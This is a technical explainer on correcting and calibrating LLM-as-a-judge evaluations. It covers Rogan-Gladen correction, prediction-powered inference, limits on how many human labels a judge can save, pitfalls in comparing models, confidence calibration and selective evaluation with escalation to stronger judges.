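The labels account for three quarters of the variance in the example, so grading more answers helps little. Even a million graded answers would only reduce the margin from 10 points to 9. Because the variance is divided by J², a judge with a J of 0.30 needs roughly four times as many labels as one with a J of 0.60 for the same margin, and more if the weaker judge's error rates are closer to 50%.

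Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers. They estimated the win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes as labels. Over 100 such random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model. The intervals contained the right win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were wide, at about ±9 to ±13 points.

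An evaluator with 200 labels could also ignore the judge. If people label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 100 correct, the estimate is 50% ± 7 points, a narrower interval than the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a system that is right half the time and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction is better only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although strong ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

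### How many correct and incorrect answers to label

In the variance formula, an error in the specificity matters in proportion to the share of incorrect answers, and an error in the sensitivity in proportion to the share of correct ones. Labels are therefore most useful on the more common kind of answer, and on the kind where the judge is less dependable. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges with low error rates:

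m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

They suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind as a pilot, estimating the error rates from those, and using the rule to divide the remaining labels. In the example, the rule gives about 107 incorrect and 93 correct answers, which is close to an even split. The split matters more when a system is very good or very bad. If the system is right 90% of the time, the judge passes 84% of its answers and the rule gives 50 incorrect and 150 correct. The margin is then 8.4 points, compared with 9.7 for an even split.

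In practice, evaluators don't know which answers are correct before labelling them. They could look for incorrect answers among those the judge marked wrong, but they would then have to weight the labels to avoid distorting the error rates. A random sample is simpler and does about as well. For the 90% system, a random sample of 200 answers would contain about 180 correct and 20 incorrect ones, giving a margin of 8.3 points. The rule is more useful for choosing among answers that are already labelled.

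### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labelled answers only to measure the judge, and ignores what they show directly about the system's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead and uses the judge to improve on them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that evaluators now commonly use. For a pass/fail benchmark, it comes down to

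estimate = share of labelled answers that are correct + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 58% of the labelled answers and 60% of the 1,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample was then probably a little worse than the rest, so the method raises the estimate by λ times 2 points. The weight λ depends on how informative the verdicts are. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method, without the "++". With m labelled and n unlabelled answers, the best value is

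λ = J × θ(1 − θ) / [(1 + m/n) × p(1 − p)]

which is 0.52 in the example. For a useless judge J is 0, so λ is 0 and the estimate falls back on the human labels. With large samples the method is therefore never less precise than the labels alone. The free Python package ppi_py estimates λ from the data by default.

The following table compares the methods on the running example, with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers. The last column shows how many labels each method would need for a margin of 5 points if the judge could grade an unlimited number of answers:

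| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | ±3 points | Not applicable (biased) |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±7 points | 384 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | ±10 points | 640 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6 points | 240 |

PPI++ needs a labelled sample drawn at random from the same population as the test answers. Suppose evaluators grade a new system that is right 80% of the time, but reuse old labels, half of which are for correct answers. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it passes 78% of the new answers. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct score, (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 80%. PPI++ with a λ of 0.52 gives 0.50 + 0.52 × (0.78 − 0.60), or about 59%. The original method, with λ = 1, gives 68%, which is closer because the old labels have less influence.

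Lee and colleagues present this robustness as the main reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when accuracy was 50% on the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% on the labelled sample, while the competing methods did not. But it is robust only to changes in the base rate, and it too becomes biased if the new system's mistakes are harder for the judge to detect. Labelling a random sample of the new system's own answers avoids both problems, and PPI++ is then the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is therefore mainly useful when new labels are unavailable.

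Other methods have less evidence behind them. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with DSL on four datasets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels did. DSL was significantly better overall but less consistent across datasets. The study estimated regression coefficients, so the ranking may not hold for benchmark scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, which can allow for a judge whose performance varies across kinds of answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression model of judge bias to adjust scores for features such as length.

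### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any such correction could save. They prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance of any unbiased method in their setting, and that even with unlimited verdicts it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − φ²)

where φ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels. In the 200-answer example φ is 0.61, so the factor is 1.6 and the 200 labels are worth at most 320.

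Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades answers correctly. In that case φ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the factor cannot exceed 2, and an evaluator saves at most half of the human labels.

The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and they are hard to pick out when the judge makes just as many. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge fails all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones. The judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time, yet half of the answers it fails are correct. The factor is only 1.8, even though the judge catches every wrong answer. For the judge in the running example, on a set where 90% of the answers are correct, the factor is about 1.3.

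The theorem also explains why Rogan-Gladen did so poorly compared with human labels alone. With a random labelled sample and unlimited verdicts, the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is (1 − φ²)/φ² times the variance from labels alone, so it is an improvement only if φ² is above 0.5. The theorem rules this out when the judge is no better than the model.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor on real data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from MT-Bench. The factor was below 2 in every case except when the strongest judges of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model, on MMLU. On MMLU it was often well below 2. Those models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

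It does depend on several assumptions, and evaluators can sometimes escape the limit by changing them:

- True scores are pass or fail. The judge may express doubt, though. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, instead of a firm verdict, raised the factor in every case. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model, but not for models about as good as the judge.
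- People label a uniformly random sample. Sampling separately from different groups of answers can help, but in the paper's experiments on strong models it rarely gained more than a factor of 2 over the same sampling without a judge.
- The judge is no better at grading than the model is at answering. This often fails when checking is much easier than solving, or when the judge has a reference solution. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the factor rises from 2 to 4.
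- The labels belong to the model under evaluation. Reusing error rates measured on another model's answers needs no new labels at all.

The last of these is the most tempting for a team that tests a new model every week, and it is also the riskiest.

### Comparing two models

Suppose the judge in our example, which passed 60% of model A's answers, passes 66% of model B's. With the same error rates, B's accuracy is estimated at (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 60%, ten points above A's. But B may write more convincing wrong answers. If the judge's specificity on B's answers is only 0.55, B's true accuracy is (0.66 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.45, or about 47%, which is lower than A's 50%.

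A confidence interval would give no warning. When both models share the same error rates, most of the formula cancels and the estimated difference is the gap in pass rates divided by J:

difference = (p of model B − p of model A) / J

With 1,000 answers from each model, the 95% interval for B's lead is about 3 to 17 points, even though B is actually 3 points behind.

Separate labels for B would remove the bias, but they might not show which model is better. With 200 labels for each model, Rogan-Gladen would put B 3 points behind with a margin of error of about 18 points, and PPI++ would give the same difference with a margin of about 8. With either result, the evaluator would have no basis for announcing that B had won.

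Leaving the scores uncorrected is no safer. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can completely reverse a ranking when it grades answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose the judge would answer 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. One model gets those 84 and 6 others right, while a better model gets the same 84 and 12 others right. The judge marks each model's extra correct answers as errors and approves the answers that it and the model both get wrong. It therefore scores the weaker model at 94% and the better one at 88%, although their true accuracies are 90% and 96%.

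### How shared error rates failed on MMLU-Pro

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied how often such comparisons go wrong. The simulations made one model 5 points better than the other and varied both J and the difference in J between the two models. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction was further from the true difference in scores than the raw scores were, and its intervals missed that difference more often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly accurate throughout.

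Sharing labels across models doesn't let PPI++ avoid the problem either. Fiedler proves that a shared sample gives unbiased results only if λ equals 1/J, and that PPI++ then becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula. Any method that shares error rates has to divide by J, which magnifies every mismatch between the models.

For a test on real data, Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose answer key supplied the true labels. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample, and the shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers only. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, where a positive number means that Gemma is better:

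| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

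In biology, Gemma was almost 5 points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The sign also reversed with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. PPI++ used no more labels in total than the shared correction, so sharing did not save money here.

Fiedler gives a formula for the bias in the accuracy of a model graded with another model's error rates:

bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

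Each difference is the graded model's rate minus the other model's, and J is the other model's value. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's, while its specificity was similar for the two models (0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma). Gemma's true accuracy was 77%, so the formula gives a bias of about −46 points. This accounts for most of the actual error of −53 points, since the shared correction put Gemma's accuracy at 24%.

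PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. An unlucky split of the questions may explain this more than the method does. When J is low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions, and it overstated the lead by a similar amount with both judges.

Fiedler proposes that evaluators report J and ΔJ with confidence intervals as diagnostics, and weaken their claims if J is low or the interval for ΔJ excludes zero. The diagnostics clearly indicated a problem in biology, where ΔJ was −0.29 with an interval of −0.46 to −0.13. In maths, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false difference with high confidence. Fiedler accepts that an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing a correction.

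ΔJ can also miss differences in how a judge treats two models, because changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out. If a judge is more lenient towards one model, passing 5 points more of both its correct and its incorrect answers, ΔJ is 0. With a J of 0.60, the shared correction would still inflate that model's accuracy by 8 points. Something similar happened with Mistral Large on the engineering questions. Its specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers and its sensitivity about 5 points higher, so the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 21 points ahead when its true lead was about 1 point.

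Evaluators who want to share error rates between models should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and reporting both is also on Fiedler's checklist. This comparison takes many labels. In the example with models A and B, specificities of 0.70 and 0.55 would be only just distinguishable with 100 incorrect answers from each model. An evaluator who has collected that many labels from both models can use them directly in PPI++ and doesn't need to share error rates.

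## Estimating whether a single verdict is right

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a judge gives the right verdict on answers known to be correct or incorrect. A user with a single verdict doesn't know whether the answer is correct, so they need the verdict's predictive value, which is the share of verdicts of that kind that are right. In the 200-answer example, 90 of the 120 answers the judge passed are correct, so a pass is right 75% of the time. Of the 80 it failed, 70 are incorrect, so a fail is right 87.5% of the time.

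These figures depend on the base rate π:

share of passes that are right = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

share of fails that are right = (1 − π) × specificity / [(1 − π) × specificity + π × (1 − sensitivity)]

With the judge's error rates unchanged, they give:

| Answers truly correct | Raw agreement | A pass is right | A fail is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 25% | 98% |
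| 50% | 80% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 88% | 96% | 44% |

Raw agreement is highest in the last row, where most fail verdicts are mistakes, so users can't rely on it to judge when to trust a verdict. They can judge this much better, with no extra work, if they know the judge's error rates and have a rough idea of the base rate.

Predictive values still assign every pass the same probability of being right, whether the judge passed a one-line date or a ten-page proof. The evaluator needs a confidence score for each verdict to tell which passes are more likely to be right.

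### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest way to estimate whether a verdict is right is to prompt the judge for its stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1, along with the verdict. This works with any model.

Token probability is the probability that the judge gives to the word or letter that expresses its verdict. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and "B" 0.1, its confidence in A is 90%. Not all providers reveal these probabilities, and they are less useful when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the judge states it, and the probability is then often close to 1.

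With repeated votes, the judge marks the same answer several times, and its confidence is the share of votes for the majority verdict. With five votes on a pass/fail question, confidence can only be 60%, 80% or 100%.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages a judge's token probabilities over both orders of a pair of answers, so that position bias isn't mistaken for confidence. For example, if a judge prefers an answer with a probability of 0.95 when it comes first but only 0.35 when it comes second, the judge's confidence in that answer is 0.65.

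*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced simulated annotators. The method prompts the judge five times, each time with five examples of how one real annotator chose between answers, and averages the five probabilities. If the judge's verdict changes with the annotator it imitates, the average moves towards 50%.

### Testing and recalibrating the scores

Suppose the judge in the running example reports confidence too. It averages 99% on 120 of its verdicts and 80% on the other 80. The 120 confident verdicts contain 6 disagreements with the experts and the other 80 contain 34. (The 120 confident verdicts are not the 120 passes, which contain 30 disagreements.)

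A reliability diagram groups verdicts by confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. Here it would show 95% right at 99% confidence and 57.5% right at 80% confidence. Both points lie below the diagonal line on which confidence equals the share right, so the judge is overconfident, especially when it is less sure.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the vertical distances from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

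ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share right − average confidence|

This judge's ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.225, or 0.114. The result depends somewhat on how the evaluator forms the groups, and with few labels even a perfectly calibrated judge will have an ECE above zero.

A low ECE doesn't make the scores useful, since this judge would have an ECE of 0 if it gave 80% confidence to every verdict. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If every verdict in a group has the group's average confidence, the judge in the example has a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.160 if it always reported 80%.

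Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.78 for the judge in the example and 0.50 for the constant 80%. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a judge can have a high AUROC and still be badly overconfident.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. The evaluator replaces 99% with 95% and 80% with 57.5%, which lowers the Brier score to 0.126. When scores vary continuously, Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from confidence to the chance of being right. Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps instead, which is more flexible but needs more labels. Either way, the evaluator should check the result on labelled verdicts not used in the fitting. Recalibrating passes and fails separately also makes sense, since in this example a fail is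 right more often than a pass. A change in the base rate changes how often each is right, so recalibrated scores don't carry over to a much easier or harder test.

Recalibration doesn't improve how well confidence scores rank right verdicts above wrong ones. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its wrong verdicts have the same confidence scores as its right ones, recalibration gives every verdict a score near 80%.

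### Overconfidence in real judges

Jung and colleagues compared several sources of confidence on AlpacaEval, leaving out ties. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the preference of most human annotators:

| Judge | Source of confidence | Verdicts right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 72% | 0.217 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Stated confidence | 72% | 0.215 | 0.55 |
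| GPT-4-turbo | Examples with random labels | 72% | 0.113 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated annotators | 73% | 0.095 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | Token probability | 62% | 0.374 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | Stated confidence | 62% | 0.414 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | Simulated annotators | 68% | 0.075 | 0.63 |

Token probability and stated confidence were both far too high. GPT-4-turbo had an expected calibration error of 0.217. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, it was about 94% confident on average but right 72% of the time. Mistral's wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher confidence than its right ones, so its scores ranked verdicts slightly worse than chance.

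Simulated annotators reduced the error a great deal, but most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over several different prompts, which an evaluator can do without any record of individual annotators. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips, GPT-4-turbo's ECE still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, 85% of the full improvement. On a set of summaries, coin flips produced about 75% of the full improvement.

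Tests by Badshah and colleagues on newer open models show how ECE can mislead. They tested three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on three benchmarks. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the same model's order-averaged score in 7 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. But the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all 12, so it separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. The order-averaged score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82.

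They also tried five repeated votes on the two smaller Qwen models. In five of six cases, the share of votes predicted whether a verdict was right no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5 or below). This is surprising, since a divided vote should suggest doubt. Voting raised accuracy by up to 10 points in these runs, but by only 1 to 3 points in Haldar and Hockenmaier's, so the test is worth repeating before giving up on votes as a measure of confidence.

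All these judges are weaker than the best current models, whose confidence may be a better or worse guide to whether a verdict is right. Evaluators can check their own judge's confidence against the labelled sample they already have.

### Accepting only the verdicts that are safe enough

Many users need only a rule for which verdicts to accept, not an exact probability for each one. In selective evaluation, the judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

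In the running example, a threshold that accepts the 120 confident verdicts gives a coverage of 60%. If experts mark the other 80 answers (40%), 194 of the 200 final marks match the experts' labels.

But 6 disagreements out of 120 is only what happened in one sample. To make a promise about new verdicts, *Trust or Escalate* uses an exact upper bound from the binomial distribution, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For w disagreements among m accepted verdicts, the bound is the largest disagreement rate R that satisfies

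P(w or fewer disagreements among m, if the true rate is R) ≥ δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the promise is false. With w = 6, m = 120 and δ = 5%, the bound is 9.6%. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample with so few disagreements would turn up less than one time in 20.

The evaluator can therefore promise at least 90% agreement on accepted verdicts, but not 95%, even though the sample's agreement rate is 95%. With a seventh disagreement, the bound would be 10.7%, and the evaluator could not promise 90% either. To promise 95%, the evaluator would need at most one disagreement among the 120 verdicts.

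### When the threshold comes from the same data

The 9.6% holds for a threshold the evaluator fixed before seeing the labels. An evaluator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that did well by luck.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With two thresholds, each has a δ of 2.5%, and the bound on the 120 verdicts rises to 10.6%, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds after trying even one alternative threshold. With four thresholds, the bound is 11.4%.

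*Trust or Escalate* avoids this cost through fixed-sequence testing. The evaluator decides on an order in advance, from the strictest threshold to the loosest, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the target, and keeps the last one that passed. Suppose the judge's confidence scores allow these four thresholds:

| Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
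| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 120 | 6 | 5% | 9.6% |
| 140 | 14 | 10% | 15.2% |

For a limit of 10% disagreement, the search passes the first three and stops at the fourth, so it accepts 120 verdicts. For a limit of 5%, it accepts only 60.

Each test can use the full δ because the search tests the thresholds in order and stops at the first failure. The promise is false only if the search passes a threshold whose true disagreement rate exceeds the limit. To do that, it must pass the first such threshold, which has at most a 5% chance of passing.

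The first threshold must still admit at least 29 verdicts for a limit of 10%, or 59 for a limit of 5%, even if none of them are wrong.

### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* then puts several judges in a row. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The cheapest judge marks every answer in a labelled sample and gives each verdict a confidence score.
2. Fixed-sequence testing sets its threshold.
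3. The next, stronger judge marks the answers that fell below the threshold. The same test sets its own threshold on those answers.
4. This continues until the last judge. With three judges, each test uses δ/3, so that the promise holds for all of them together.
5. On new answers, each judge passes what it is unsure of to the next, and the last one abstains.

Splitting δ loosens the bound. With two judges, the bound on the 120 confident verdicts in the running example would again be 10.6%, so the evaluator would need a stricter threshold or more labels.

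Jung and colleagues tested a row of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo with 500 labelled answers and a δ of 10%. They repeated each experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data and counted how often the accepted verdicts reached the target on the test part. These are the results for comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement:

| Method | Coverage | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
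| GPT-4-turbo, all verdicts | 100% | 0% of runs |
| GPT-4-turbo, verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold that met the target in the sample | 58% | 48% |
| Three judges with the upper bound | 56% | 91% |

The third row shows why the bound is needed. A threshold that just meets the target in the sample misses it on new data about half the time. The bound made meeting the target far more likely and lowered the three judges' combined coverage by only two points.

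On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the three judges covered 63% of the comparisons and reached the target in 91% of runs. Each judge ran five times, so the whole procedure cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4-turbo once on every comparison. The paper nevertheless presents the method as cheap, because GPT-4-turbo handled only 17.5% of the accepted comparisons. With a single run per judge, the procedure did cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo, and coverage fell only from 63% to 61%.

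The judges also tended to abstain where annotators disagreed more. For answers the judges accepted, an average of 90% of annotators shared the majority preference, compared with 82% for those they declined.

### Newer methods and what they promise

Most of the methods published in 2026 try to raise coverage, but they make different promises, so their results are hard to compare directly:

| Method | Promise | Target in the tests | Coverage | Result |
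|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Holds for at least 90% of labelled samples | 85% or 90% agreement | 56% to 63% | Reached in 91% of runs |
| *SCOPE* | Holds on average over labelled samples | 10% error | 25% to 98% | Average error 9.7% to 9.9% |
| Margin-adaptive ranking | As in *Trust or Escalate* | 85% agreement | 37% to 85% | Reached in 43% to 95% of runs |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Holds for 95% of labelled samples, if the thresholds were fixed in advance | 20% error | 14% to 100% | Average error within the target |

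#### SCOPE

*SCOPE* accepts as many verdicts as possible while the number of errors in the labelled sample stays at or below

target error rate × accepted verdicts − 1

For 120 accepted verdicts and a target of 10%, this rule allows 11 errors, whereas the exact bound allows 6. At the same target, Badshah and colleagues report coverage between 25% and 54% on MT-Bench, compared with 17% to 23% for their own rerun of *Trust or Escalate*. The looser rule explains part of the difference. The rerun also used the share of five votes as its confidence score, which has only three levels, so the threshold could barely be adjusted.

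The guarantee is also weaker because it covers only the average error across calibrations, and an evaluator calibrates only once. An average of 10% could mean an error of 7% after half of the calibrations and 13% after the other half. With a specialised judge on MT-Bench, the error averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so nearly half of the runs probably exceeded 10%.

Even the average isn't fully guaranteed. The proof assumes that the labelled verdicts and a new one are interchangeable once the threshold is set, but only the labelled ones were used to set it. Consider a judge that guesses at random, so that it is wrong half the time whatever its confidence. *SCOPE* will normally abstain on everything. But in about one sample of labelled verdicts in 1,000, the ten most confident are all right, which satisfies the rule. *SCOPE* accepts new verdicts only after such samples,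 and half of those it accepts are wrong, so the error rate among accepted verdicts is 50%, not the 10% target. This hardly matters for a decent judge with several hundred labels, and the measured averages stayed within the target, but it contradicts the claim that the guarantee holds however weak the judge is.

Stricter targets greatly reduce coverage. With a target of 5% on MT-Bench, coverage was only 2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 7% for Llama 3.1 70B. Human disagreement probably explains much of this. Two people agree on only about 81% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties, so a judge can match a single person's choice 95% of the time only on the clearest pairs.

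#### Learning a better confidence score

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that agreement with people doesn't always rise with confidence, even with simulated annotators. They trained a small neural network to rank verdicts, using the judge's probabilities under many sets of examples. The network ranked verdicts better than the older scores did on every dataset they report. For Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for simulated annotators.

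They then used the network's learned scores in the procedure from *Trust or Escalate*, with two sequences of judges on four datasets. The procedure should have reached its target in at least 90% of runs. It did so in two of the eight settings with simulated annotators, and in the same two with the learned scores. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless replies, it reached the target in only 52% and 43% of runs with the learned scores, and in none with token probabilities.

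Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement. That can explain low coverage, because the search may stop early. It shouldn't invalidate the guarantee, though, since fixed-sequence testing doesn't require the disagreement rate to rise from one threshold to the next. Chance variation in the test data can lower the success rate by several points, but not to zero, so either the search departed from the strict procedure or the labelled and test data differed. Until someone finds the cause, evaluators should check the guarantee on their own held-out labels.

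#### Looking up the facts before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) deals with factual questions, where a judge may have low confidence because it lacks the relevant facts. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web, reads the top three results and judges again. It abstains only if its confidence in the second verdict is also below the threshold for that verdict.

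With Qwen3 8B as both judge and answering model and a lenient target of 20% error, this raised coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. At a target of 10% error, coverage on the same questions was 2%. The search results made the judge less sure about 14% to 29% of answers, which is why the second threshold is needed.

The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the pair used in the main results comes from a search of all combinations on a sample of 1,000 answers, which can mean up to a million pairs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* separately reports a version with the Bonferroni correction. In the main results, another language model, Qwen2.5 7B, decided whether an answer matched the reference, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model, which also makes mistakes.

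#### Choosing among many answers

When a judge chooses among 20 answers, even a good one has to divide its probability among many options, and its confidence becomes a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a higher confidence threshold gave lower agreement with people. Random ordering would give a rate of 0.5. For Qwen2.5 72B judging summaries, the rate rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.34 with 20.

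The method first draws up a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability 1 − α. It then picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains, with an error rate of at most ε when the favourite is on the list. If α and ε are both 10%, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement. This assumes, without proof, that the shortlist is at least as reliable for the answers the judge accepts as for the rest, though the data support that assumption.

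### Limits of a guarantee

All these promises describe accepted verdicts as a group. In the table of four thresholds, the 100 most confident verdicts contain 2 disagreements and the next 20 contain 4. The error rate is therefore 5% for the whole group but about 20% for verdicts that only just cleared the threshold. For a user with one of those verdicts, recalibrated confidence is more informative than the promise.

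The average can hide a weak task in the same way. If 10 of the 120 confident verdicts concern proofs and 4 of those are wrong, the group as a whole still meets the promised 90%, but a confident verdict on a proof is wrong 40% of the time. An evaluator can set a separate threshold for each task, but promising 90% then requires at least 29 confident labelled verdicts per task with no disagreements, or more if there are any.

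Errors in the human labels matter too. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench dropped from 55% to 15%, and with 10% reversed, to 2%. The true error rate stayed below the target, so random mistakes make the method too cautious. Mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators make it not cautious enough, because they count as agreement.

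The guarantee also no longer applies when the new answers differ from the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change, in which the labelled and test conversations came from different models on the same website, and the targets still held in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues tested a larger change. When they set the threshold on RewardBench, where judges make fewer mistakes, and applied it to MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error was 15% to 20%, above the 10% target. When they set it on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena and applied it to RewardBench, the error was 4% to 7%, so the threshold was stricter than necessary.

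Such a change does not always make the judge abstain more often, so an evaluator can miss it. With the RewardBench threshold, Qwen2.5 32B accepted 98% of verdicts on both RewardBench and MT-Bench, but its error rate rose from 10% on RewardBench to 19% on MT-Bench. An evaluator would have needed fresh human labels on a random sample of accepted verdicts to detect the problem.

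## Showing users when to trust a verdict

An evaluator who has tested a judge thoroughly has dozens of figures, and most users need only one or two of them. The right ones depend on what the user has to decide:

| User | Decision | Most useful figures | Where to show them | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer repairing a judge | What to change in the prompt or rubric | The four counts for each task, with the answers behind the errors | In the tool where the developer edits the prompt | Read the disagreements, fix their cause, and test on fresh labels |
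| Reader comparing systems | Whether one system is better | Corrected scores and the interval for their difference | Beside the scores | Treat the systems as tied if the interval includes zero |
| Person acting on one verdict | Whether to accept it | How often verdicts of this kind are right | Next to the verdict | Accept it, check the answer, or pass it to a reviewer |

The pooled agreement of 80% in the 200-answer example is of little use to any of them. A developer, for instance, could not tell from it that 14 of the 30 wrongly passed answers were proofs.

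### Tools for developers

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A model proposes criteria and drafts several checks for each, as code or judge prompts, while the developer marks some outputs as good or bad. The program keeps the checks that best fit those marks. A "report card" then shows the share of bad outputs that the checks caught (their specificity) and the share of good outputs that they wrongly failed (1 minus their sensitivity). EvalGen calls the share caught "coverage", a use of the word unrelated to abstaining. For each criterion, the developer can also see how many good and bad outputs passed and failed.

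EvalGen's alignment score is the harmonic mean of the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs passed. It is a poor substitute for the two shares themselves. In one test, on records of doctor-patient calls, the checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones, for an alignment score of 48%. Checks that failed half of all outputs at random would have scored 50%. Youden's J ranks the two sets of checks correctly, with 0.23 for the real ones and 0 for the random ones.

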